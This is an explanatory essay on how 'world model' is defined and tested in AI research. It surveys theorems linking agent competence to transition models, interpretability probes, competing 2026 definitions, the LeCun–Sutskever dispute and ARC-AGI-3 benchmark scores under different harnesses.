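A second theorem shows that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need no world model. An agent in cell 3 that wants to reach cell 4 in one step should move right whether the move works 90% or 20% of the time, as long as moving left is worse. Its choice therefore reveals almost nothing about that probability.

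Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal is stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

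The theorem is about information in the agent's behaviour. An agent could in principle be a lookup table that lists an action for every goal and history, and the procedure would extract a correct model from it, as a person can from the 14-entry table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that an agent plans with the model. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function, not a representation of the state.

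In practice, a lookup table for long goals would be impossibly large, so a real network that met the conditions would presumably calculate its choices from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect an internal world model, but it is an argument about efficiency and is not part of the proof.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that causal interventions risk circular reasoning. In their view, researchers who edit a network's representation of the world and expect its behaviour to adapt sensibly are already assuming that it has a causal world model. This argument is not very convincing, because the expectation can fail. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, for example, the board representation that the probes found mostly had no causal role.

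### Extensions to random choices and hidden states

The original theorem leaves out agents that act randomly and agents that can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that act randomly, the proof requires δ to be below ½. An agent that flips a coin between the two sides of every bet always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but we can't learn anything about the environment from its choices.

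Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The researcher can offer the agent a bet on either r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If a move works with probability 0.9, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, the chance of 22 is 0.098, and the chance of a single failure is 0.1. An optimal agent therefore prefers 21 successes to a single failure, but prefers a single failure to 22 successes. From these two choices alone, the researcher can infer that the move's probability of success is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

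When extended to hidden states, the theorem applies even to an agent that never finds out where it is or whether it has reached its goal. Suppose an agent walks the slippery corridor with no sensors. It still has to choose between "at most k successes" and "more than k successes", and to choose well it has to know how often the move works. After choosing, it can wander at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually attempt the move often enough.

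Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and says it arises because the goals refer to the real states. If the goals referred only to observations, a completely blind agent could be optimal without encoding anything about the corridor. The result might also not hold if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes a different approach to hidden states. He uses bets about future observations, and requires the agent to do well on average instead of on every goal. Suppose an event has probability p and the agent backs the less likely outcome with probability w. Its regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

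δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½|.

If p is 0.9, the regret is 0.89w, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 on such bets backs the wrong outcome at most about 6% of the time. If p is 0.51, a wrong choice adds very little regret, so low regret is little evidence that the agent has the information.

Nayebi uses this to prove that some agents need memory. On a floor that is not slippery, the sensor reads "no wall" in both cell 3 and cell 4, but moving right gives "no wall" again only from cell 3. The agent has to bet on the next reading. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will choose each bet with the same probability in both, so it will lose half the time on average. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

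This comes closer to an internal world model, because it concerns what the agent stores. But an agent could meet the requirement by storing the complete log of readings and moves without working out which cell it is in. A transformer can do something like this, since it can look back at its whole input. Nayebi gets a stronger result by assuming that the memory contains no unnecessary distinctions. Any two agents with almost no regret on the same bets must then have equivalent memories, up to a relabelling. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem uses limited memory in a similar way.

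Even then, a linear probe might miss the state, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did, because a relabelling can be complicated.

How much of the world an agent has to encode also depends on the bets it is offered. Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below ½, and Nayebi proves that a researcher can't in general recover the probabilities themselves from such bets. To recover them, the researcher has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. An agent also need not encode distinctions that none of its tasks depend on. If all its goals are the same in the red and blue corridors, it can treat the corridors as one, as a value-equivalent model can.

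The theorems also do not guarantee every kind of causal knowledge. An agent may encode that moving right works nine times out of ten and moving left eight times out of ten. These probabilities do not determine whether moving left would have worked on an occasion when the agent slipped while moving right. Nayebi shows that such questions cannot be answered from the transition probabilities, even when the agent is optimal.

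### When does prediction recover hidden variables?

Most networks learn by predicting data, and have no goals and place no bets. For these networks, the data and the training task are not enough to determine the hidden variables that produced the data without further assumptions. In mathematical terms, the hidden variables are not identifiable.

Suppose two hidden variables are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. A plot of many examples, with one variable on each axis, shows a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives new horizontal and vertical positions that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that recovered the rotated pair would fit the data exactly as well as one that recovered the original pair. The same is true for other distributions, because a mathematical transformation can turn them into such a cloud and back.

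*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) argues that this result is too pessimistic about neural networks because they tend to settle on simple functions. The paper represents all data as bits with the value 1 or −1 and measures a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits it multiplies together in any one term. When a network first calculates a hidden variable and then uses it, the total complexity is the sum of the two steps' degrees.

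Suppose a hidden variable is the product of three input bits, and a task requires a simple multiple of it. Calculating the answer directly has degree 3. If the network calculates the hidden variable first and then the answer, the degrees add up to 3 + 1 = 4, so a bias toward low complexity does not favor representing the variable. With ten different tasks of this kind, the degrees add up to 10 × 3 = 30 for separate calculations, but only 3 + 10 = 13 if the tasks share the hidden variable.

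Zhang, Chen and Chen prove general versions of both results. Going through a hidden variable is never simpler than the best direct solution to a single task, but a shared representation is simpler across many tasks if it makes enough of them easier. They also give conditions under which a network that minimises complexity in this sense will recover the true hidden variables, though the outcome also depends on the network's architecture.

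This gives a theoretical reason why a network trained on varied text might learn more about the world than one trained on a single kind of sequence. But the argument depends on the observed data completely determining the hidden variables, which a single sensor reading in the corridor does not do. It also depends on the network finding the solution with the lowest complexity, and real training only tends in that direction.

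Zhang, Chen and Chen also tested architectures based on their analysis. They report that these did better than transformers and other standard networks at extending polynomial functions beyond the training range and at learning physical laws. The physical laws task comes from Kang and colleagues' study of moving balls, in which video models did badly outside their training range, so the choice of architecture may have contributed to those failures.

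### Looking inside generators and agents

The theorems do not show what any particular network contains. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg remark that a system called a world model may not contain one, and this applies to the first Genie as well as to Ha and Schmidhuber's system.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The robot's network turns camera images into motor commands, and it contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. A researcher could look in a video generator's activations for the position of the camera or of objects that have gone out of view.

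Image generators provide one of the clearest positive results. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which generates flat pictures and received no information about depth in training. Linear probes of its activations could estimate which parts of a scene were near and which were far, even early in the removal of noise, before a person could easily make out the picture. Editing these activations changed the layout of the finished image, so the network was using the information.

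That is evidence of a causal internal world model, but the model covers only a single still scene, so in Andreas's terms it is a map rather than an orrery. The evidence does not show that the network could predict what would happen if something in the scene moved.

Latent dynamics models have to predict movement, but what they encode about the state depends on how they were trained. For instance, LeWorldModel's vectors did not fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper, and MuZero's latent state need not match the board at all. These models must keep the information their own predictions depend on, but this may not include the property a researcher is looking for.

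Some agents develop internal world models without being designed to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence from Wijmans and colleagues (2023) of map-like representations in agents that had learned to navigate. These agents had no component for predicting the environment. Their training rewarded them for reaching the right place, and remembering the layout helped them do that.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban without a separate world model. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Using linear probes, they found representations of where the agent would move and which way it would push each box. Editing these representations changed what the agent did, which suggests that they worked as a plan.

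A plan to push a box several squares represents future effects of the agent's actions, so this agent seems to have something closer to a dynamics model than Othello-GPT's representation of the current board is. But it is one kind of agent in one game, and its network repeats its internal calculations several times before each move, which may make planning easier to learn. Other agents trained without a model may not plan this way.

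### Agents that carry their own predictor

Some developers now train one network both to choose actions and to predict their results, so that the agent does not need a separate simulator. Zhu relates the two tasks through a joint distribution over actions and results, which can yield a policy, a prediction of what an action will do, and a guess about which action caused a change.

Suppose an agent in cell 3 of the slippery corridor moves right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time, and each move works nine times out of ten. These are the joint probabilities:

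| Action | Ends in cell 2 | Stays in cell 3 | Ends in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The row totals, 0.2 and 0.8, are the policy. Dividing 0.72 by 0.8 gives 0.9, the world model's predicted probability that a move right will work. Dividing 0.08 by 0.1 gives 0.8, the probability that an agent that stayed in cell 3 had tried to move right.

A network that learns the whole table has both a policy and a world model. If it learns only the row totals, it still has a policy, but you can't work out from those two numbers how slippery the floor is. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires the agent's choices for many different goals, not just one.

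Zhu points out that text about actions and their consequences trains a language model in all three kinds of prediction. Robotics researchers have begun to combine them deliberately in "world-action models", which generate both future observations and actions.

*Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a language agent write out a forecast before it acts. The forecast briefly describes what is likely to happen if the agent follows its plan and gives a percentage chance of success. The team argues that a separate simulator slows the agent down and may not match the way the agent behaves.

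Their first attempt failed. They took a model already trained on ordinary records of agents at work, fine-tuned it on examples that contained forecasts, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned to write text that looked like a forecast, but the content was often wrong. They call this the "format-capability gap". A written forecast is therefore not by itself evidence that a model can predict.

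The team then added an earlier stage of training to teach prediction, which made three stages:

1. A program takes a large collection of records of agents at work and picks moments in them. A language model summarises what happened next and estimates the chance of success, and the program inserts this text before the agent's action. The agent's model learns to predict the inserted text from what came before it.
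2. The agent learns from a smaller set of examples to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for completing the task, for mentioning events in its forecast that later happen, and for giving accurate percentages.

The reward for accurate percentages is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated chance of success and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that says 80% gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If it succeeds half the time, its average reward is 0.16 when it says 80% and 0.25 when it says 50%, so the accurate percentage gets a higher average reward.

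The team trained a two-billion-parameter model and report that it consistently did better than models trained with other methods on web search and mathematical reasoning. These results support the method as a way to train agents, but they are weaker evidence about what is inside the network, because the forecast is part of its output. Researchers would need probes and interventions to show that the model also represents the state of its environment internally and that its actions depend on that representation.

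### Which implications hold

| If a system... | Does it have the other kind of world model? |
|---|---|
| generates a convincing environment | Not necessarily. Stable Diffusion represents depth and uses it, but a generator with too short a history can lose track of the state. |
| predicts future latent states accurately | It must carry the information that its own predictions depend on. This need not include every property of the real state, or be readable by a linear probe. |
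| achieves many long goals | Its choices determine an approximate transition model, under Richens and colleagues' assumptions. It must represent the state compactly only if its memory is also limited. |
| achieves only immediate goals | No, it can be optimal without one. |
| represents the current state internally | Not necessarily. It may be unable to predict what an action would do, or may not use the representation at all. |

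Researchers could test the last case directly. In the corridor, they could edit a network's activations to encode cell 4, give the network the move "left", and use a probe to check whether the activations now encode cell 3. If this worked for all ten combinations of cell and move, the network would contain a latent dynamics model as well as a representation of the state. The Othello experiments checked which moves the network predicted to be legal after an edit. This tests whether the network uses the board, but not whether it updates the edited board correctly after the next move.

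## Have attempts at a common definition succeeded?

No definition has won general acceptance, although people who build world models have come closer to agreeing on one. Between April and November 2026, researchers and companies published at least nine definitions or classification schemes. Several of the later ones require a world model to keep track of a state and predict how actions change it. They differ on whether systems that only generate scenery count, and most do not cover a representation that researchers discover in a network trained for something else. In October, Zhu still called the concept "loosely defined".

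Daily Sabah's *World models emerge as AI’s next frontier beyond text* observes that people often define "world model" according to the technology they hope to build. It therefore helps to know who proposed each definition.

### Sorting systems by what they produce

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) is an essay by the company's founder, Fei-Fei Li. She starts from the loop of state, observation and action, and sorts systems by which part of it they produce:

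- **Renderers** produce observations, usually images for people to look at, so what matters most is that they look right. Her examples include Genie 3 and World Labs' own RTFM.
- **Simulators** produce state, meaning geometry and physics accurate enough for an architect to rely on or for a program to train a robot with. Li describes Marble as the company's first move into this area.
- **Planners** produce actions. Her examples include model-based systems and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

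Li calls the simulator the linchpin. She argues that a model that has mastered simulation can determine both what a scene looks like and what an action will do, whereas one that has mastered only rendering or only planning cannot do the other two. World Labs sells Marble, so it has a commercial interest in this ranking.

Marble is an incomplete simulator by the essay's own standard. Li defines state as a complete description of the world, including every object's position, velocity and properties, but Marble supplies only the shapes and surfaces. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that, compared with traditional simulators, generative world models offer less precise control, return less information about the state and produce output that is harder to verify.

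The planner category is odd for a different reason. In agent training, the policy uses the world model but is not part of it, as Chu and colleagues make explicit. Li's category would include a robot policy that turns images directly into movements without predicting anything. It would even include the agent that always moves right in the corridor, so both would count as world models.

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that Li classifies the outputs of a representation rather than the representation itself. The same internal model could produce an image, a state or an action, depending on what the user requests. The laboratory's best example is Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a single system that generates video in one mode, predicts the results of actions in another and chooses actions in a third.

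Li would probably accept the example. Her essay describes the three functions as projections of one underlying understanding, and she expects a single model to perform all of them eventually. The laboratory also keeps her categories and adds a second axis for whether a model represents the world as observations, latent states or explicit 3D structure.

### World models as compression

The laboratory defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. No computer can reproduce every physical process, so the model must keep what matters for reasoning and control and discard the rest. On this view, a good compressed model can generate video, but that ability isn't what makes it a world model.

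The corridor example shows the appeal of the idea. The lookup table would need 2,046 entries to cover sequences of up to ten moves, while the transition table would still need only ten, because it contains the rule that produces every entry in the lookup table.

But the definition is hard to apply. All computers have finite resources, so that condition excludes nothing, and the laboratory does not specify how accurate the compression has to be. The definition also requires a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, yet the laboratory's classification includes Dreamer and Genie 3, which do not.

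It later gives a more practical rule, which is to reserve the term for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how that state changes over time (and under interventions, where relevant), and make testable predictions.

The paper comes from a team that works on physical AI, and its main definition covers only the physical world. That would exclude Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts what terminals and websites return. The paper discusses extending the idea to chemistry, biology and small organisations, but it treats social systems as a speculative case and rejects the label "world model" for unconstrained models of whole societies.

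### Understanding, predicting and levels of capability

The laboratory takes another distinction from *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, a survey by Jingtao Ding and colleagues. The survey divides the field into implicit representations, which help a system understand the world, and predictions of the world's future. A system can fail at one without failing at the other. A model might infer exactly the state that a robot needs and still generate ugly images, while a video generator with beautiful output might lose track of an object behind a door.

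The Shanghai team thinks understanding should come first, with prediction as a way to test and refine it. Many systems do both, so the division doesn't separate them cleanly. Dreamer, for instance, infers the current state and then predicts the next one. But Ding and colleagues explicitly include "world knowledge learned by models", which covers internal world models.

Chu and colleagues classify capabilities instead, in a preprint that has not been through peer review. They propose three levels:

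- **L1, Predictor:** The model predicts a single step, such as that moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 5.
- **L2, Simulator:** The model combines steps into long rollouts that stay usable, respond correctly to changed actions and obey the laws of the environment. It could predict where an agent will be after 50 moves and how the answer changes if move 20 is left instead of right, without ever sending the agent through a wall.
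- **L3, Evolver:** The system revises its own model when its predictions keep failing. If someone added a sixth cell to the corridor, it would have to trace its errors to the assumption that there is a wall beside cell 5, store a corrected rule, and test the rule before relying on it.

The requirements for L2 are independent. A model can generate a smooth, coherent video that ignores the user's controls, or obey the controls but let the agent walk through a wall. Chu and colleagues also stress that one system can work at different levels at different times. Their scheme covers digital, social and scientific environments as well as physical ones, so it can include Qwen-AgentWorld.

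These labels have acquired a second meaning. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) uses L1 for a world model that advises the agent before the agent acts, L2 for one that helps to train the agent, and L3 for one that continues to improve together with the agent, each improving the other. A web agent that simulates several steps before each click needs an L2 model in Chu and colleagues' scheme, but it is only at L1 in the other scheme because the simulation doesn't change the agent's policy. A table in the later paper compares the two schemes and calls them aligned "in spirit, not in definition".

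### Predictive models and generative simulators

The June 2026 survey *World Models* gives three properties that separate a world model from an ordinary predictor. A world model predicts the effects of particular actions, can produce rollouts of many steps, and makes predictions that help with decisions. The survey recommends the name "predictive world models" for systems that forecast future states from actions and support decisions, and "generative world simulators" for systems that produce realistic sensory data but may not allow interactive control.

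Having two names is practical because a system could get an excellent score on a common measure of video quality and still be useless for predicting what an action will do. Developers often judge video models by the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. A lower distance is better, and the survey cites a finding that one can halve it by selecting videos in which nothing moves.

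Three proposals that appeared between April and June 2026 define "simulator" differently. For Chu and colleagues it means a model with reliable multi-step rollouts, and for Li it means a system that produces accurate state. In the June survey it can mean a system with no interactive control, which is close to what Li calls a renderer.

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) describes how this affects research. Researchers rarely apply the standard measures for generated video to the latent dynamics models and action-conditioned video models they use to control agents. They do apply those measures to general video generators, which they rarely use for control. The survey finds no single kind of world model that researchers can readily compare with an ordinary robot policy under one protocol.

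The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* reports on another attempt to define the term more strictly, by a project called OpenWorldLib. Its definition requires perception, interaction and long-term memory. This excludes text-to-video systems such as Sora, which LeCun also doesn't count as world models. The exclusion goes against the commercial interest of one participant, Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator.

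The newest proposal, *WorldFoundry*, puts the persistence of state at the centre. It describes a generative world model with three functions:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ)

zₜ₊₁ ~ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, cₜ)

ôₜ₊₁ ~ g(· | zₜ₊₁)

The first infers the state, z, from the history of observations and actions, h. The second predicts the next state after an action or other intervention, c. The third generates the predicted observation, ô. If a user knocks over a vase in a generated room, leaves and comes back, the vase should still be on the floor, because the intervention has to change the state in a way that limits later predictions. If a new observation shows that somebody has picked the vase up, the model has to revise its state.

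Under this definition, producing realistic pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to count as a world model. The developers have a stake in the definition, since the same paper presents their software for running and evaluating such systems. But other researchers can test the definition.

A September 2026 survey, also called *World Models*, takes a similar position. It classifies systems by a "functional contract" under which a model must maintain a state that matters to whoever or whatever uses it, predict the results of permitted interventions, and make those predictions available for evaluation or choice. This contract and the Shanghai team's practical rule are the closest the builders have come to agreement.

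### Marcus's demand for explicit knowledge

None of these proposals would satisfy Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LeCun. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model needs "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, causality, people, objects and events. He thinks formal reasoning requires such knowledge, and that systems without it will keep making things up.

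Marcus supports LeCun's decision to look beyond language models but considers JEPA just another opaque neural network. This follows from his view, which he has defended since at least 2020, that trustworthy AI needs to combine neural networks with the symbolic methods of early AI. The hand-written models of the 1960s, such as SHRDLU's table of blocks, fit his description of a world model better than anything current developers call by that name.

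A linear probe can retrieve the board from Othello-GPT, but Marcus probably does not mean this kind of retrieval. A researcher has to train the probe first, and the network has no general way to look up a square and reason about it. His standard therefore concerns how a system stores its knowledge, so accurate predictions alone cannot meet it.

Chu and colleagues come close to Marcus on the need for symbols. They regard Newton's laws as a world model in compact symbolic form, which scientists can inspect and revise piece by piece. They accept latent states for prediction and simulation but argue that a system that revises its governing laws will need symbols.

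### Four systems under seven proposals

Applying the proposals to the same four systems makes the disagreements easier to see. World Labs itself classified Genie 3 and Marble, and the Shanghai team classified those two and Dreamer. The other entries are inferences from the published criteria.

| Proposal | Genie 3 | Marble | Dreamer agent | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Renderer | Simulator that also supplies material for rendering | Planner | No category |
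| *A Definition and Roadmap* | Renderer that predicts observations | 3D structure, between renderer and simulator | Latent simulator with a policy | Outside the main definition; may meet the practical rule |
| *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* | Predicting | Nearest to predicting, as an environment | Both | Understanding |
| Chu and colleagues | L2 for short periods | No level, since it predicts no changes | L2 in environments it has learned | At least L1 |
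| *World Models* (June) | Between the two types | Generative world simulator | Predictive world model | Neither type |
| *WorldFoundry* | Partly, while its state persists | No, since it has no dynamics | Yes | Unclear |
| Marcus | No | Only for geometry | No | No |

Dreamer fits the most proposals, all except Marcus's, because it infers a state, predicts how actions will change it and uses the predictions to improve a policy. Marble is the most disputed case. World Labs puts it in the category it considers most important, but it barely qualifies as a world model under other proposals because its scenes are static.

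Only Ding and colleagues' survey has an explicit category for Othello-GPT. The June survey mentions world knowledge in language models in its overview of the field, but neither of its two recommended names covers it. Some of the other attempts could include Othello-GPT if read generously. It might even qualify for L2, because its moves stay legal for nearly a whole game. But it would qualify because of its behaviour, so a network that behaved the same way without a readable representation of the board would qualify too.

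Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, which come from interpretability research, can't be used to classify Genie 3 or Dreamer from behaviour alone. The builders' progress towards agreement hasn't produced a common definition because their criteria describe what a system can do, whereas interpretability researchers want to know how it does it.

### Is having a world model the same as understanding?

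People argue over the label partly because they take a world model as a sign of understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that Othello-GPT was a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and that he was comfortable saying they understand the world to some extent.

In *Beyond World Models*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) reject this inference. They use "world model" for internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and they set aside video and 3D systems as irrelevant to the question. Drawing on three cases from philosophy, they argue that having such a model is not enough for understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems cannot understand anything.

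The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. A signal runs down one track if the network of dominoes finds a divisor, and down another if it finds none. Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino on the "divisor" track never fell. Someone using a model that tracks each domino can answer that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs, but the illuminating answer is that 641 is prime.

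The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré pointed out that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying the primes on a finite list and adding 1. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so the list must be missing a prime. A program can verify each step, but understanding the proof includes seeing that Euclid added 1 to make a number that no prime on the list can divide.

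The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. The jumps are easy to picture and simulate. But Karl Popper argued that nobody understands the theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. A jump between two fixed orbits releases a fixed amount of energy, which determines the light's frequency.

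An obvious reply is that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi think this amounts to saying that "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states". They argue that if researchers can add any state they like, no failure of understanding could count against the theory.

That answer is effective against the general theory that understanding consists of having a world model, but less effective against claims about a particular network. A researcher could decide in advance to use a probe and an intervention to test whether a network represents primality. The network could fail the test, so the claim that it represents primality is falsifiable.

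Even if the network passed, it might represent the fact that 641 is prime without being able to use that fact to explain anything. A similar problem could arise in Othello. Corners are valuable for winning because a disc there can never be flipped. A network trained on random legal moves could track every disc perfectly and still give no preference to corners, because nothing in its training depended on winning.

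## How does the choice of definition affect research priorities and money?

People who define "world model" differently disagree about what today's AI systems lack, and so about what to build next. In February and March 2026, investors put about $2 billion into two start-ups, World Labs and AMI Labs, which promise world models in different senses of the term. The case for AMI Labs depends heavily on the claim that large language models, which attract far more money, don't have a world model.

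### LeCun against Sutskever

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs the next month. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes a stronger version of this claim, that language models are "completely incapable" of doing so.

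Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, claimed the opposite in a March 2023 interview, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that a network trained to predict the next word is learning a world model, because text is "a projection of the world". He argued that to compress the statistical patterns in text really well, a network must represent the process that produced the text. Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah agree with Sutskever, according to a Quanta Magazine passage reproduced in oook.info's *'world model' in AI*.

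Both men had a commercial interest in their answer. Sutskever's employer sold language models, and LeCun's company is developing an alternative to them.

LeCun and Sutskever disagree partly because they define "world model" differently. LeCun's definition requires the ability to predict what actions will do, while Sutskever's requires only a representation. A network that encodes the agent's cell in the corridor but cannot predict the result of a move has a world model by Sutskever's definition but not by LeCun's. The two could agree on every fact about that network and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Finding a representation of the board in Othello-GPT supports Sutskever's claim without contradicting LeCun's.

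To find the empirical part, imagine that neither side may use the term "world model". They would still expect different things to happen:

- **LeCun** would expect agents built on language models to plan badly in unfamiliar surroundings, however much text they train on. He would expect the worst results with video and industrial sensors, for which French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless". He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks that manipulating symbols is most of what reasoning consists of.
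- **Sutskever** would expect models that predict text better to represent more of the world, and to use what they represent in situations that no text describes.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* lists two other explanations for the success of language models: they may approximately retrieve memorised training data, or they may have learned many brittle shortcuts. If either is right, we would expect good results on familiar tasks and sudden failures after small changes, like those of the taxi networks that could not handle detours.

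LeCun also has a numerical argument that text is not enough. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends the brain about one byte per second along each of a million nerve fibres. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. But this counts raw bytes. LeCun's own case for JEPA is that most of the detail in video isn't worth keeping, so a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of vision. The calculation shows that children get a lot of data without reading, but not how much a network could learn from either source.

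### Language models in unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests part of the empirical dispute quite directly. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out how the game responds to its actions, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so it measures how quickly the agent learns as well as whether it finishes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score well below 100% can therefore be better than a typical person's.

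Early results supported the sceptics' view, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 7.8%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back the model's moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

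ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons, on a set of games separate from the public ones:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, and the best run in the Provider Adapter harness cost $18,817. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than its best score in the Standard harness.

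OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

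Memory matters here for the same reason as in the five-cell corridor, where the agent can find its position only by remembering earlier readings and moves. A low score in the Standard harness may mean that the model failed to infer the rules, or that it inferred them but did not retain them. Sol's 7.8% partly reflects the harness, so it does not prove that Sol could not model a new environment.

The same problem affects claims of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

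### What the scores show about an internal model

Astra's results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions at all. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that had to work out the game for itself probably could not do this without predicting what its moves would do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could solve the games.

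The results also make it harder to attribute Astra's ability to memorised answers, because the rules of each game were unfamiliar. Brittle shortcuts are also a less likely explanation than before, but Astra may still have a large stock of general tricks for puzzle games.

ARC Prize describes Astra as turning games into "compact symbolic world models", meaning the notes that Astra wrote for itself. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes set out the order in which to extend, retract and shorten parts of a mechanism.

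These notes describe a state and planned changes to it, but they are not an internal world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because they are part of the model's output. ARC Prize analysed what Astra wrote and did, not its activations. A model can also write a convincing description without using it to choose its next move. Researchers could test this by changing the player's position in a note and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match. This causal intervention on the notes would be much easier than editing a network's activations.

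Astra scores better in the Provider Adapter harness, but there is less evidence of how it achieved that score because it can rely on private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This resembles the planner described in the slides for LeCun's Brown lecture (LeCun, 2026), which uses a world model to predict the results of actions and searches for actions that accomplish the task. In PRO-LONG, though, the world model was code that a language model had written during the game. Whether Astra itself has a world model again depends on how the term is defined, but the combination of Astra and its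 programs clearly has one, at least for that game.

LeCun could reply that these games belong with coding and mathematics. OpenAI notes that its models receive each frame as text, and ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic and have a narrow format and fixed goals. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that Astra could control a robot or a chemical plant, and it doesn't contradict LeCun's claims about video and sensors.

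But if he makes this reply every time a language model masters an environment, reclassifying the environment as symbolic afterwards, his claim no longer predicts anything. He would need to name in advance some tasks without cameras or sensors that language models will keep failing.

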